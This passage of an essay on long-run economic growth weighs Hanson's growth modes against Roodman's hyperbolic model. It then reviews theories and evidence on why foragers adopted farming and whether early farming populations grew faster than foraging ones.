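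That is roughly the pattern to expect if something new arrived around 1800 and growth then settled at a new rate. Roodman concedes that nineteenth-century growth seems to have broken with the past. But the slow decades since 1990 count against both sides, because Hanson's preferred fit also predicted acceleration. The formula $1/(Bg)$ shows roughly how far off Roodman's model now is. For infinity to be 28 years away in 2019, with $B$ at 0.55, output should have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year.

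Comparing how closely the two kinds of curve fit gives only limited evidence for choosing between them. Hanson tried a hyperbola, and its average error was 10 per cent. But each of his own fits has eight adjustable numbers (in the preferred one, three growth rates, three levels and two powers), while a hyperbola has at most three. A hyperbola is also smooth and makes no allowance for shocks that last. Roodman's equation, which has four adjustable numbers, is the more serious alternative, and a fair test would use both models to predict each century from the ones before.

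### How good are the ancient figures?

All of this depends on estimates of how many people were alive at dates such as 5000 BC. For later periods, scholars have some evidence, such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For the rest, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies many of the figures, admitted that they had sometimes, though "not often," "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Errors in ancient estimates distort growth rates more over short periods than over long ones. If one of two estimates a thousand years apart is wrong by a factor of two, which is plausible for antiquity, the growth rate between them is off by 0.07 percentage points a year. Hanson's farming mode grows at only 0.076 per cent a year, so this error can make a millennium of normal growth look like stagnation, or like growth at twice the normal rate. Over ten thousand years, the same error hardly matters. The data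 are therefore much better for estimating the farming era's average growth rate than for determining whether growth was steady or accelerating within it.

For foraging, even the average growth rate is uncertain. Roodman starts his series with four million people in 10,000 BC. Growing to that number from Hanson's ten thousand people in two million BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which matches Hanson's first fit. The foraging growth rate is thus close to a straight line through three guesses. It also depends heavily on the start date. If one began with the same ten thousand people in 200,000 BC, when our own species was young, the doubling time would be about 22,000 years. Farming would then be about 24 times as fast as foraging, compared with 246 times in Hanson's estimate.

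Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* is the best-known critique of the continuous view, and it centers on doubts about the early data. Garfinkel also objects that the models built on this data can stop predicting hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is estimated from more recent figures, and that innovation probably drove less of the growth before modern times than the models assume. For example, farming populations could grow for centuries by spreading known crops onto new land. Garfinkel concludes that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than people might suppose.

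*Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, shows that the predicted date of the explosion depends heavily on the period chosen. A curve fitted to all of DeLong's series has a $B$ of about 0.5 to 0.75, in line with Roodman's estimate. But a curve fitted to the years AD 0 to 500 puts the explosion between 1700 and 2000, one fitted to 500 to 1000 puts it around 2100, and one fitted to 1300 to 1950 puts it in the late twentieth century.

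Defenders of acceleration can fairly reply that the exact value of $B$ matters much less than whether it is above zero, and that an argument against Kremer's high estimate doesn't refute the lower one. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that if Garfinkel is right and growth came in separate modes, then Hanson's extrapolation replaces Roodman's, and it too has an enormous acceleration within a century or so. Karnofsky still thinks continuous acceleration is a reasonable, if ambiguous, reading of the record, and grants that the case for a future explosion would be somewhat weaker without it.

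The two pictures agree if one extends them far enough. By Hanson's ratios, a mode that doubles every two weeks would give way to one that doubles every couple of hours, and so on, soon reaching infinity. This supports Karnofsky's argument about the future more than it supports the idea of successive bases. That idea depends a good deal on whether something new began to accumulate around 5000 BC and again around 1800, or whether the same loop of people and ideas ran faster.

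A gradual transition doesn't settle the question either. Industry reached different countries at different times, so a sharp change in each could still add up to a slow bend in the world total. In 2000 Hanson described farming as arriving abruptly, but he later came to expect that it arrived about as smoothly as industry did. *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes growth as speeding up from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears much older than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of the kind of objects usually found at much later sites. Those finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but they fit continuous acceleration as well as they fit a smooth transition between eras.

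### What two transitions can establish

The safest inference is that growth rates can change. Even allowing for errors in the ancient figures, output took centuries to double in the farming era and now takes about two decades. Growth has been steady for several generations, but that is a short part of the record. A later report from Open Philanthropy argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough evidence to rule out another large change.

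We can't tell from totals what caused the changes. Hanson added the names "hunting", "farming" and "industry" to his terms afterwards, and the curves would fit equally well without them. He looks for the real industrial mode among things that were already doubling at the right pace before the economy was. His best candidate is scientific activity, because the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, but he calls this evidence weak.

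The record says very little about when another transition might come. Suppose that a mode has some fixed chance of ending each time world product doubles, and that one starts with no firm opinion about how large that chance is (formally, a prior proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the chance per doubling). By Hanson's count, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, while industry has had about ten and is still going. The probability that industry lasts at least $n$ more doublings is then

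$$\left(\frac{26.7}{26.7+n}\right)^{2}.$$

The median wait for the next transition is 11 more doublings, or about 210 years at the recent pace. The transition has a one-in-ten chance of coming within 27 years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than a thousand. The chance that it comes within a century is about 30 per cent, well short of Hanson's "likely", and even this figure assumes that a faster mode exists to be found.

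## Why did foragers take up farming?

Hanson estimates that output in the farming era grew by about 4 per cent every fifty years. Nobody could have noticed growth that slow, so the people who took up farming must have had reasons that mattered within a season or a lifetime. Farming was probably a harder way to get food than foraging at first, so ease is unlikely to have been one of those reasons.

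### Food per hour of work

Nobody recorded how long people worked for their food 10,000 years ago. The economist Samuel Bowles, in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), used the nearest substitutes: recent foragers, and recent farmers who grew cereals with hand tools, mostly where land was plentiful. Leaving aside risk and delay, the measure for a crop is

$$\text{kilocalories per hour} = \frac{K f c}{H\,(s + p)},$$

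where $K$ is the harvest in kilograms, $f$ the share of it that people can eat, $c$ the kilocalories in a kilogram, and $H$ the hours in the field. The number $s$ adds the work that goes into grain lost in storage or kept for seed, and $p$ is the hours of husking and grinding for each hour in the field.

Counting seed, spoilage and processing time can more than halve the estimated return from farming. Suppose an hour in the field yields a kilogram of wheat, three quarters of it edible, which provides about 2,550 kilocalories. If a sixth of the harvest goes to seed and spoilage, and each hour in the field requires another hour of processing, the return falls to about 1,060 kilocalories per hour of work.

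In WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), Bowles concluded that farming "was not a bargain". His averages are 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work for 15 cultivated cereals and 1,662 for five foraging populations, so farming returned 63 per cent as much as foraging. Farmers who live on two crops also suffer more from a bad year than foragers who eat many species. Bowles estimates that this risk is equivalent to losing 8 per cent of the farmers' food and 2 per cent of the foragers'. Allowing for the risk and for the wait between sowing and eating lowers farming's relative return to 58 or 59 per cent.

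The sample has only five foraging populations, and they differ a great deal from each other. The probability of such a gap arising by chance is below 1 in 200 by one statistical test and nearly 1 in 13 by another. But most of the known biases make farming look better. Recent farmers have metal tools and much better crops (46 per cent of a wild einkorn harvest is edible, compared with 76 per cent for the modern domesticated plant), while recent foragers live mainly on land that farmers didn't want. The main bias in the other direction is that some of the farmers were short of land, and Bowles raised all the farming figures by 8 per cent to allow for it. The exact ratio could easily be wrong, but a large advantage for the first farmers looks unlikely.

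Farming produced far more food per hectare than foraging. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) cites an estimate that a hectare of early European wheat could supply over two thirds of the calories for a family of five. Foragers used about 6,000 hectares per family, roughly 4,000 times as much land for the same food, though they took little from most of it. This makes the shift to farming more puzzling, because farming saved land but required more labour, at a time when the world had plenty of land and perhaps five million people.

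A little farming could still have been worthwhile. A forager who plants a small plot gives up only the least rewarding hours of foraging, and those may have yielded less than the plot did. This explains small-scale planting better than a full shift to farming. As people forage less, they seek only the best wild foods and have to extend their fields onto worse or more distant ground. Bowles points out that, by this reasoning, the switch should have stalled halfway.

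### Shorter and more evenly fed

The bones of early farmers also suggest a hard life. Since the 1980s, researchers have found that adults became shorter in most places where farming replaced foraging. According to a review in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), the likely causes are a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and infections that spread in settled villages. In a few places, height did not fall, or even rose briefly. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock measured 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe and describe a recovery that took 6,000 years (*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, 2016).

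But height depends on ancestry as well as food. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) used ancient DNA to estimate how tall people's genes would have made them. European hunter-gatherers had genes for tallness, and predicted height fell sharply with the shift to farming. Part of the decline in skeletal height may therefore reflect a change in who was living in Europe. Farming also can't account for trends that began before it. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) traces changes in body size, activity and diet in the central Mediterranean over the millennia before and after the transition.

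Harris lines are another kind of evidence, one that depends less on genes for height. They are layers of spongy bone left by the sudden growth that occurs when a starving child starts to eat again. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024) reviews counts for seven pairs of populations from before and after the change to farming. The lines became markedly rarer in five pairs, stayed about the same in one, and increased slightly in one. Foragers in the Central Ohio Valley averaged 165 cm in height and had 11 lines each. Their farming successors were about 3 cm shorter but had only four lines each.

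Foragers seem to have eaten well on average and gone hungry for part of the year, while farmers ate less but more regularly. Farmers could still have faced a greater risk of famine, since stored grain can feed people through an ordinary winter but not through several failed harvests.

Bones are poor evidence of what people wanted. People would not have noticed a 3 cm loss of height over many generations, and crowding and disease can stunt children even where food is easy to get. The Natufians, who lived in the Levant at the end of the ice age, became shorter when they settled in villages and began storing food, before cereals were a staple.

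### Too many mouths

The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that people turn to more laborious ways of getting food when their numbers rise. The anthropologist Mark Cohen argued in 1977 that the slow growth of the world's population had eventually pushed foragers into planting.

*Spread of the cycles* (2024) describes the shift to farming in terms of diminishing returns. The more people hunt and gather in a territory, the less each extra hour of foraging brings in. An extra hour of early farming brought in about as much as the one before, because there was always more land to clear. Beyond a certain population density, then, some farming alongside foraging becomes worthwhile, even if farming is no better than foraging was in less crowded times.

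The main objection is that populations grow much too fast for this to explain the date. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, use the standard equation for a population that grows at rate $r$ when it has room and slows as it fills its territory. The time needed to go from a fraction $z_0$ of the maximum to a fraction $z$ is

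$$t = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{z\,(1-z_0)}{z_0\,(1-z)}.$$

At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, a population takes about 920 years to go from 1 per cent of what the land can support to 99 per cent. Starting with ten thousand people in the whole Old World adds only about 500 years. Modern humans had at least 30,000 years before farming, so population pressure must have been high for most of that time and can't explain why farming began when it did.

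The calculation also changes how we should interpret Hanson's doubling time of about 230,000 years for the hunting era. Foragers with enough room could have doubled their numbers in about 70 years, so Hanson's figure measures how slowly the limit on their numbers rose.

Evidence from graves supports the same conclusion. Archaeologists can use the ages of a population's dead to estimate whether it was growing, and Bowles and Choi cite such work showing that farming in the Levant followed almost eight centuries of stable or falling population. In Europe and North America, the declines before farming lasted even longer. Wild food could still have become scarce if it declined faster than the population did. But Abu Hureyra in Syria, one of the best-studied early farming villages, began as a foragers' settlement in an area rich in gazelle and wild plants.

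*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* (2016) also treats population growth as the trigger, but links it to farming through conflict within groups. Growth, or the threat of raids, leads people to live in larger groups, where they quarrel more over who gets what. Farming can be one way to reduce those quarrels, even if it yields no more food for the effort.

### A climate that stayed the same

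Richerson and colleagues think that the ice-age climate made farming impossible. Their evidence comes from Greenland ice and from sea and lake sediments, which preserve traces of past temperatures. Off California, the sea temperature swung by about 8°C during the last ice age, compared with about 2°C since. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Plants would also have grown more slowly because the air held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 when the ice age ended.

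Learning to live mainly on plants takes a long time, because people have to work out a balanced diet, divide work differently, and reorganize the year around the harvest. Even in the Near East, where the shift was fast, going from light use of plants to farming villages took about 4,000 years. In the ice age, the climate would have changed again long before anyone got that far, but about 11,600 years ago it became warm, wet and unusually stable.

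Richerson and colleagues also argue that farming then became unavoidable. A group that gets more food from each hectare can support more people, and can eventually buy out, absorb or drive away neighbours who get less. Farmers also hunt the game their foraging neighbours depend on. Richerson and colleagues call this process a competitive ratchet. It depends on food per hectare, so it would work even if Bowles is right about food per hour. It also means that only a few groups had to choose farming for reasons of their own.

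The theory explains well when farming began, but not where. Every continent except Antarctica had a more stable climate after the ice age, yet people invented farming independently in only about ten places. By 11,000 years ago, the Jomon people of Japan were living in villages, eating a lot of plants and making large amounts of pottery, but they didn't take up advanced farming until rice arrived from the mainland about 2,500 years ago. Most of western North America and Australia had no farming until Europeans came. The theory's claim about what happens "in the long run" is hard to refute if that can mean more than 8,000 years. Its claim about the ice age is easier to test, since a single lasting farming culture from that time would disprove it, and archaeologists haven't found one.

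The idea that a *bad* climate forced people to farm now has less support. It relied on a cold spell between about 12,900 and 11,700 years ago, when many archaeologists thought cultivation began. Bowles and Choi argue from newer dates that the first domesticated crops in the Near East came after the cold spell, and those elsewhere long after. The Natufians seem to have responded to the cold by becoming more mobile again. However, people could have cultivated wild plants for centuries before domesticating them, so cultivation could still have begun at the very end of the cold spell.

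### Summers, winters and granaries

Matranga agrees that climate was the cause but attributes the shift to larger differences between seasons. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit increased these differences until, about 12,000 years ago, the Northern Hemisphere had stronger seasons than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Foragers in temperate zones had rich summers and harsh winters, and those in monsoon zones had a long dry season.

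In Matranga's model, the year has two months, and a band can live on a hill or in a valley. The hill provides $1+\sigma$ units of food in July and $1-\sigma$ in December, where $\sigma$ measures the strength of the seasons. The valley provides nothing in July but $1-\sigma+\gamma$ in December, a little more than the hill. A band that moves between them gets the most food. A band that settles on the hill loses the extra $\gamma$, but it can store part of July's surplus and eat one unit in each month. Because a hungry month hurts more than a feast helps, the band does better to settle when

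$$(1+\sigma)(1-\sigma+\gamma) < 1.$$

Let $\gamma$ be 0.2. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, a mobile band eats 1.5 units in July and 0.7 in December. The product is 1.05, and the band keeps moving. When $\sigma$ is 0.7, it eats 1.7 and 0.5, the product is 0.85, and settling is better, even though the band gives up an eleventh of its food. In this account, people settled in order to store food, and planting was a small further step because they already lived beside their stores.

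The model's most attractive feature is that it explains why farmers could be shorter and yet have fewer Harris lines. It also fits the evidence on where and when farming began reasonably well. An 8°C larger temperature gap between summer and winter is associated with farming starting 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier (Matranga gives both figures). The estimated chance of inventing farming in any 500-year period is 1 in 2,600 for a place with average conditions and 1 in 77 where the seasons are strongest.

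These odds are much less secure than they look, because they are based on only seven inventions of farming. When Matranga drops the places that never adopted farming, the effect on invention is no longer statistically significant. The order of events is a better test. In his model, stronger seasons came first, then settling, then storage, then farming. Matranga checks four predictions about this order in each of the seven places and finds support for 22 of the 28. In Mexico, however, people grew some crops before they settled or stored much food, and in eastern North America they stored a little, then planted, and only later settled. Gaps in the archaeological record could explain some of the mismatches, but storage probably didn't lead to farming everywhere.

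### Who owns the harvest?

About fifty years ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. Other Batek harvested it and felt obliged to share it with the whole group, as was their custom with any large amount of food. The two men gave up farming.

Bowles and Choi think that sharing rules like these kept most foragers from farming. Sharing makes sense for a hunter who kills a large animal one week and nothing the next, but it removes the reason to clear a field and guard it for months. One family can't solve this by claiming its crop as property, because the claim has no effect unless the neighbours respect it. The Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, presented an earlier version of the theory in 2013, in which farming and property made each other possible. Ownership gives people a reason to farm, and it causes fewer disputes over crops and livestock than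 over a moving herd of gazelle, because people can fence a field and recognize a goat.

The theory predicts that the change should be rare, because many people have to switch rules at about the same time. Suppose each household has a 10 per cent chance of trying the new rule in a given period, and the rule holds only if at least half of the households try it in that period. With 12 households, the rule takes hold about once in 1,850 periods. With 100 households, the chance is about 1 in $10^{23}$ per period. Bowles and Choi accept this implication, and suggest that people in villages of a hundred families talked it over and decided together.

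They also think ownership usually came before farming, among settled foragers with houses, stores and gear worth protecting. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, people fished with nets and floats that individuals or families probably owned, and later added beans and avocados. At Çatalhöyük in Anatolia, 9,000 years ago, households kept their crops in storerooms that were hard to reach, but they displayed the results of the hunt openly. Rulers are unlikely to have imposed the new rules of ownership, because the first states in the Near East appeared about 6,000 years after the first domesticated crops.

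The evidence for early ownership is thin, because before writing people left few traces of who owned what. Much of the argument depends on a claim about the Peruvian case that is qualified with "probably". Bowles and Choi also cite 870 small-scale societies, mostly described in the mid-twentieth century, to show that people tend either to farm or to forage. About 23 per cent got at most 15 per cent of their food from farming, another 23 per cent got at least 85 per cent from it, and 21 per cent got between 35 and 65 per cent. If societies were spread evenly, those shares would be 15, 15 and 30 per cent. Societies that mix farming and foraging are therefore less common than they would be under an even spread, but they are not rare.

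Australia had good farmland, and people in nearby New Guinea were farming by 7,000 years ago, but Australians kept foraging. Bowles and Choi say Australians lacked the right kind of property. Matranga says the jump in seasonality happened only in the Northern Hemisphere. Since Australia lacked both by these accounts, we can't use it to choose between the theories. Native Californians had clear ownership of boats, stores and bead money but didn't farm, so property was evidently not enough. Bowles and Choi are more confident about the Near East than about the rest of the world, and they don't claim to have found "the answer".

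### Small steps, some of them backwards

The archaeology suggests that people took up farming much more gradually than a band would adopt a new tool, which makes all these theories harder to state. At Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, people tended wild cereals 23,000 years ago and had stone tools for harvesting and grinding them. They seem to have given it up, and archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years. Herders in the Libyan Sahara kept Barbary sheep for only a short time.

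Later sites show a similar mixture. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* reports that people there collected wild cereals, but that cutting them with sickles was only a minor part of their plant gathering. They probably also plucked the ears by hand or pulled up whole plants, and may have saved the sickles for the short time when the grain was ripest. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* (2018) found considerably more grains of other wild grasses than of wild wheat and barley at Chogha Golan, in the Zagros foothills, although people there may already have been sowing barley.

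*The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* (2018) treats the shift to farming as a series of small steps, each of which gave people a little more control over their food plants. The process took up to 5,000 years for rice in China. People in Mexico were growing squash by about 10,000 years ago, some 4,000 years before maize and beans began to make full-time farming possible.

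If that is right, people decided each year whether to plant a little more, and hardly anyone faced the choice between living by foraging and living by farming that Bowles's averages describe. This also suggests an answer to his puzzle about the switch stalling halfway. Each generation of sowing and harvesting changed the plants, so a plot that wasn't worth the trouble for one generation might have been worth it for their descendants. Bowles and Choi leave this slow improvement out of their model, and admit that the model is poorly suited to studying long transitions.

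### Stores that people could add to

Whether foragers gained something they could build up matters to the idea that societies shift to whatever accumulates faster. Population pressure only meant more people living off the same land, which gave them nothing new to accumulate. A stable climate can't be accumulated either, but it let people keep adding to their knowledge of local plants. Earlier swings in climate had made such knowledge useless.

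In Matranga's account, people filled granaries with grain they meant to use up. If stored cereals lose about 10 per cent a year, as Bowles assumes, half of an untouched heap is gone in less than seven years. The settled life that came with granaries mattered more than the stored grain, because people who stayed in one place could own heavy grindstones and solid houses, while foragers who moved every few weeks had to carry whatever they kept.

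Only the property theory makes a lasting store part of the reason to farm. Herds breed, and a cleared field is still there the next year. Seed also improved as people replanted it, so it is perhaps the best candidate for a new base, though nobody can have started farming with that improvement in mind.

Even so, Bowles and Fochesato (2024) find in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* that large differences in wealth were rare and short-lived in western Eurasia for at least four thousand years after farming began. Families who owned fields and animals could presumably add to them, but they seem to have lost these gains to heirs, neighbours or bad years. The number of farmers is more likely to have grown steadily over those millennia than the wealth of any one family.

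## Did farming populations outgrow foraging ones?

If farming spread because farmers multiplied, farming populations should have grown faster than foraging ones. Nobody counted people in prehistory, so researchers infer growth from three kinds of evidence, which give different results: skeletons, the DNA of living people, and the number of dated remains at archaeological sites.

### Graves and family trees

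Where women bear many children, a large share of the population is young, and so is a large share of the dead. Archaeologists therefore estimate birth rates by counting the skeletons of people who died between about 5 and 19 as a share of everyone who died at 5 or older. They leave out younger children because small bones often decay. In *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions* (2011), Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel used data from 200 cemeteries and from records of more recent peoples, ranging from the ancient Levant to the twentieth-century North American Arctic. He found that births rose abruptly when mobile foragers took up farming. He argues that women who no longer carried small children from camp to camp used less energy and so could conceive again sooner.

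Estimates from cemeteries suggest that births rose by about two per woman, but the death rate can't be estimated from skeletons, so neither can the growth rate. If the death rate had stayed the same, a rise from four births per woman to six would have made a population grow by about 1.6 per cent a year, or a thousandfold in a little over four centuries. Populations grew far more slowly than that, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births.

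Geneticists mostly work with mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. It mutates at a roughly known rate, so researchers can draw a dated family tree. When a population grows, few maternal lines die out, so the tree has many branches from that time. In 2011, Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain used this method on 425 mitochondrial genomes, after separating the lineages typical of farmers from those typical of foragers. They found that populations in Europe, southeastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa expanded at about the time farming began, and grew about five times as fast as in earlier expansions of foragers. Hawks (2011), in *Growing genetic data suggest a two phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, sees the African results as support for two phases of growth, one before 30,000 years ago and one after farming spread.

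Sorting lineages this way can bias the result, though. A lineage may be typical of farmers today because it multiplied, so choosing it partly guarantees that the tree will show an expansion. In *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) used more than 1,700 genomes from twenty populations and found no change in population size that matched the arrival of farming. Most of the changes they found were much older, and some may come from groups dividing and mixing rather than from changes in the number of people. They accept the archaeological evidence that populations grew, so their result may reflect the method's limits more than what happened to early farming populations.

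### Growth of 0.04 per cent a year

The third method estimates population from rubbish. More people leave more charcoal, bone and seeds, so archaeologists add up the radiocarbon dates from a region. They spread each date over the years it could belong to and correct for the decay of older remains. The height of the resulting curve represents the relative size of the population.

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) estimates population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foragers there grew in number by 0.041 ± 0.003 per cent a year. Other researchers had found about the same rate for Australia and for European societies that were farming or starting to farm. Population estimates that don't use radiocarbon give 0.03 to 0.05 per cent a year for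 each continent. The paper concludes that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate, and that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, regulated it.

A population growing at 0.04 per cent a year doubles about every 1,700 years. In Hanson's early growth modes, the doubling time was 224,000 years for hunting and 909 years for farming. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado therefore grew about 130 times as fast as the hunting mode, and the Europeans grew about half as fast as the farming mode. If Zahid and colleagues are right, farming accounts for at most a factor of two in the 246-fold increase in growth rate between the two modes.

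This result calls for caution. The fit stops 6,000 years ago, just before the curve for Wyoming and Colorado levelled off and then declined for a total of 3,000 years. Including those years would lower the foragers' growth rate. Zahid and colleagues suggest that people may have moved away, since the curve for North America as a whole has no such decline. But the continental estimate is 0.05 ± 0.03 per cent, a range that includes Hanson's rate for farming. The comparison is also between different continents, so other differences between Europe and the Rocky Mountains could have hidden an effect of farming.

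It is also strange that any population should grow so slowly for so long. A standard approximation for the growth rate is

$$r \approx \frac{\ln R_0}{T},$$

where $R_0$ is the number of daughters who replace each woman, allowing for deaths, and $T$ is the length of a generation. With $T$ at about 25 years, a 1 per cent rise in births adds 0.04 percentage points to yearly growth. Zahid and colleagues calculate that women had to bear 4.11 children on average to keep growth at 0.04 per cent, if they survived as well as recent foragers. At 4.15 children, growth would have doubled. No society controls its births that closely, so something must have kept pushing births and deaths back towards balance.

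### Booms that radiocarbon misses

Recent forager populations grow much faster than this. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) lists growth rates for five peoples, from 0.26 per cent a year for the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa to 2 per cent for the Ache of Paraguay. At 1 per cent a year, a hundred people would become billions in less than 2,000 years.

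Tax records of the Sámi, who lived by hunting and fishing in northern Scandinavia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, show growth of 1 to 3 per cent a year, interrupted by crashes. Modern medicine and peace therefore may not explain the high rates. War parties caused one crash. Another came between 1645 and 1655, after rapid growth, when Sámi communities were complaining of hunger and a lack of game.

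Tallavaara and Jørgensen then checked whether such crashes would show up in radiocarbon dates. They took a simulated population of foragers that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, and added the usual dating errors. The resulting curve no longer showed the booms and crashes, only the average population, which followed the amount of wild food.

On this interpretation, the 0.04 per cent figure, like Hanson's for the hunting mode, measures only how fast the limit on population size rose. That would make the calculation of 4.11 births meaningless.

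| Population | Growth per year (%) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's hunting mode | 0.0003 | 224,000 |
| Foragers, Wyoming and Colorado, 13,000–6,000 years ago | 0.041 | 1,700 |
| Foragers, Australia, last 5,000 years | 0.04 | 1,700 |
| Hanson's farming mode | 0.076 | 909 |
| Hadza foragers, Tanzania, recent | 1.6 | 43 |

Farming populations had booms and crashes too. In the central Mediterranean, the number of dated sites began to rise 8,100 years ago, peaked about 600 years later, and then declined for a thousand years, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu sped up about a century after people there began growing rice. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*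 (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) also finds faster growth after farming arrived, both in cemeteries and in radiocarbon dates. These results don't contradict Zahid and colleagues, who measured averages over several thousand years. A population can grow at 1 per cent a year for three centuries, lose most of the gain, and still have a long-run average growth rate close to zero.

Booms that fade can't be the whole explanation, because farmers did end up living more densely than foragers. If farming raised the population limit tenfold, and growth was otherwise the same as among foragers, the rise would add about 0.03 percentage points to the average yearly growth rate over 7,000 years. That would bring the rate to about 0.07 per cent, close to Hanson's farming mode. The disagreement is therefore about whether early European farmers averaged 0.04 or 0.07 per cent, and counts of dated rubbish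 may not be good enough to settle that.

The better climate after the ice age produced more wild food, which could explain why foragers' numbers grew as well. But it explains a one-time jump better than 7,000 years of steady growth, and it fits poorly with Australia, where foragers' numbers seem to have kept growing over the last 5,000 years, long after the climate had settled. Perhaps they were still learning to get more from the land, or perhaps the remains of recent camps have survived better than those of older ones.

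Hanson's hunting mode is probably the least reliable figure in the table, and foragers after the ice age clearly don't fit it. The growth of foraging populations may have helped cause farming. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* argues that growth came first in the region around seven sites with the earliest domesticated plants. If so, a correlation between farming and growth would partly reflect growth that preceded farming.

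### More births and more dead children

Early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than foragers, so it is puzzling that their numbers grew. Some of the Agta of the Philippines have settled down and begun to grow crops while others still move between camps, which allows the two ways of life to be compared. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta. In the more settled camps, people had more viral infections and parasitic worms, and more of their children died. Yet women who settled and took part in farming had more births for their age and ended up with more surviving children.

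In an invented example, a mother who bears five children and loses 30 per cent of them raises 3.5 on average. If she bears seven and loses 45 per cent, she raises 3.85. The population grows faster in the second case even though more than twice as many children die, and this can happen without anyone preferring it or even noticing it.

The Agta are only one people, and modern settlement exposes them to outsiders' diseases as well as outsiders' food. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024) made a much broader comparison in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures*, which covers 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Women had a median of 4.6 children in foraging societies, 5.6 in societies with simple farming, and 4.1 in those with intensive farming. These groups overlapped so much that a society's type predicts almost nothing about how many children a woman has. But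 individual women who spent more of their time farming had more children, with one standard deviation more farming associated with about a third of a child more.

By the formula above, an extra third of a child would add about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth if death rates stayed the same, and the population would then double roughly every two centuries. Comparisons between whole societies are far too imprecise to detect such a difference, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence against it. But the association was weak or absent in several of the societies, and nearly all of them now have some wage work and schooling, both of which are linked to smaller families.

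According to *Spread of the cycles*, settled life also made children more useful. A child can weed a field or watch goats, but does little for a band of hunters. More children meant more farming, which supported more children.

### Migrants or imitators?

Farming could have spread because farmers moved or because foragers copied them. The best-known model of migration is the wave of advance, which Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza applied to Europe in the 1970s. Farmers multiply, their children move a short distance in any direction, and those who end up beyond the last fields find room to multiply again. The edge of the farmed area then moves forward at a steady speed,

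$$v = \frac{2\sqrt{rD}}{1 + rT/2},$$

where $r$ is the growth rate on empty land, $D$ measures how far people move, and $T$ is the length of a generation. The bottom half of the fraction allows for the years children spend growing up before they leave. With growth of 3 per cent a year, $D$ at 12 square kilometres a year and a generation of 30 years, the edge advances about 0.8 kilometres a year. Archaeologists find that farming crossed Europe at roughly 1 kilometre a year.

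The agreement is good, but the inputs come from populations far from the early farmers in time and place. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* takes its growth rate from settlers on nearly empty land, such as Pitcairn Island, Tristan da Cunha and the early United States, and its migration distances from the Majangir, a farming people in Ethiopia. A growth rate estimated from early farmers' cemeteries falls in the same range as the settlers' rates.

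The model also makes the result of Zahid and colleagues less surprising, because the only population growth that affects the wave's speed is at its edge. If the farming population there had grown at just 0.04 per cent a year, it would have advanced about 140 metres a year and taken more than 20,000 years to cover 3,000 kilometres. Behind the edge, growth could fall to almost nothing without slowing the wave. Farming could therefore cross a continent in a few thousand years even if most farming populations, most of the time, grew no faster than foraging populations elsewhere.

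But foragers can also grow at 1 to 3 per cent when they have room, so the wave needs a reason why farmers found room where foragers had none. The likely reason is that the same land feeds more farmers. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, put this into a pair of equations:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \gamma_H H\left(1-\frac{H}{K_H}\right) - \delta_H HF,$$

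$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \gamma_F F\left(1-\frac{F}{K_F}\right) + \eta\,\delta_H HF - \delta_F HF.$$

$H$ and $F$ are the numbers of foragers and farmers, $K$ is the most people of each kind the land can support, and $\gamma$ is how fast each group grows when it has room. For farmers, $\gamma$ includes newcomers from outside. Each $\delta$ measures losses from contact, whether people die of violence or disease or leave, and $\eta$ is the share of the lost foragers who become farmers.

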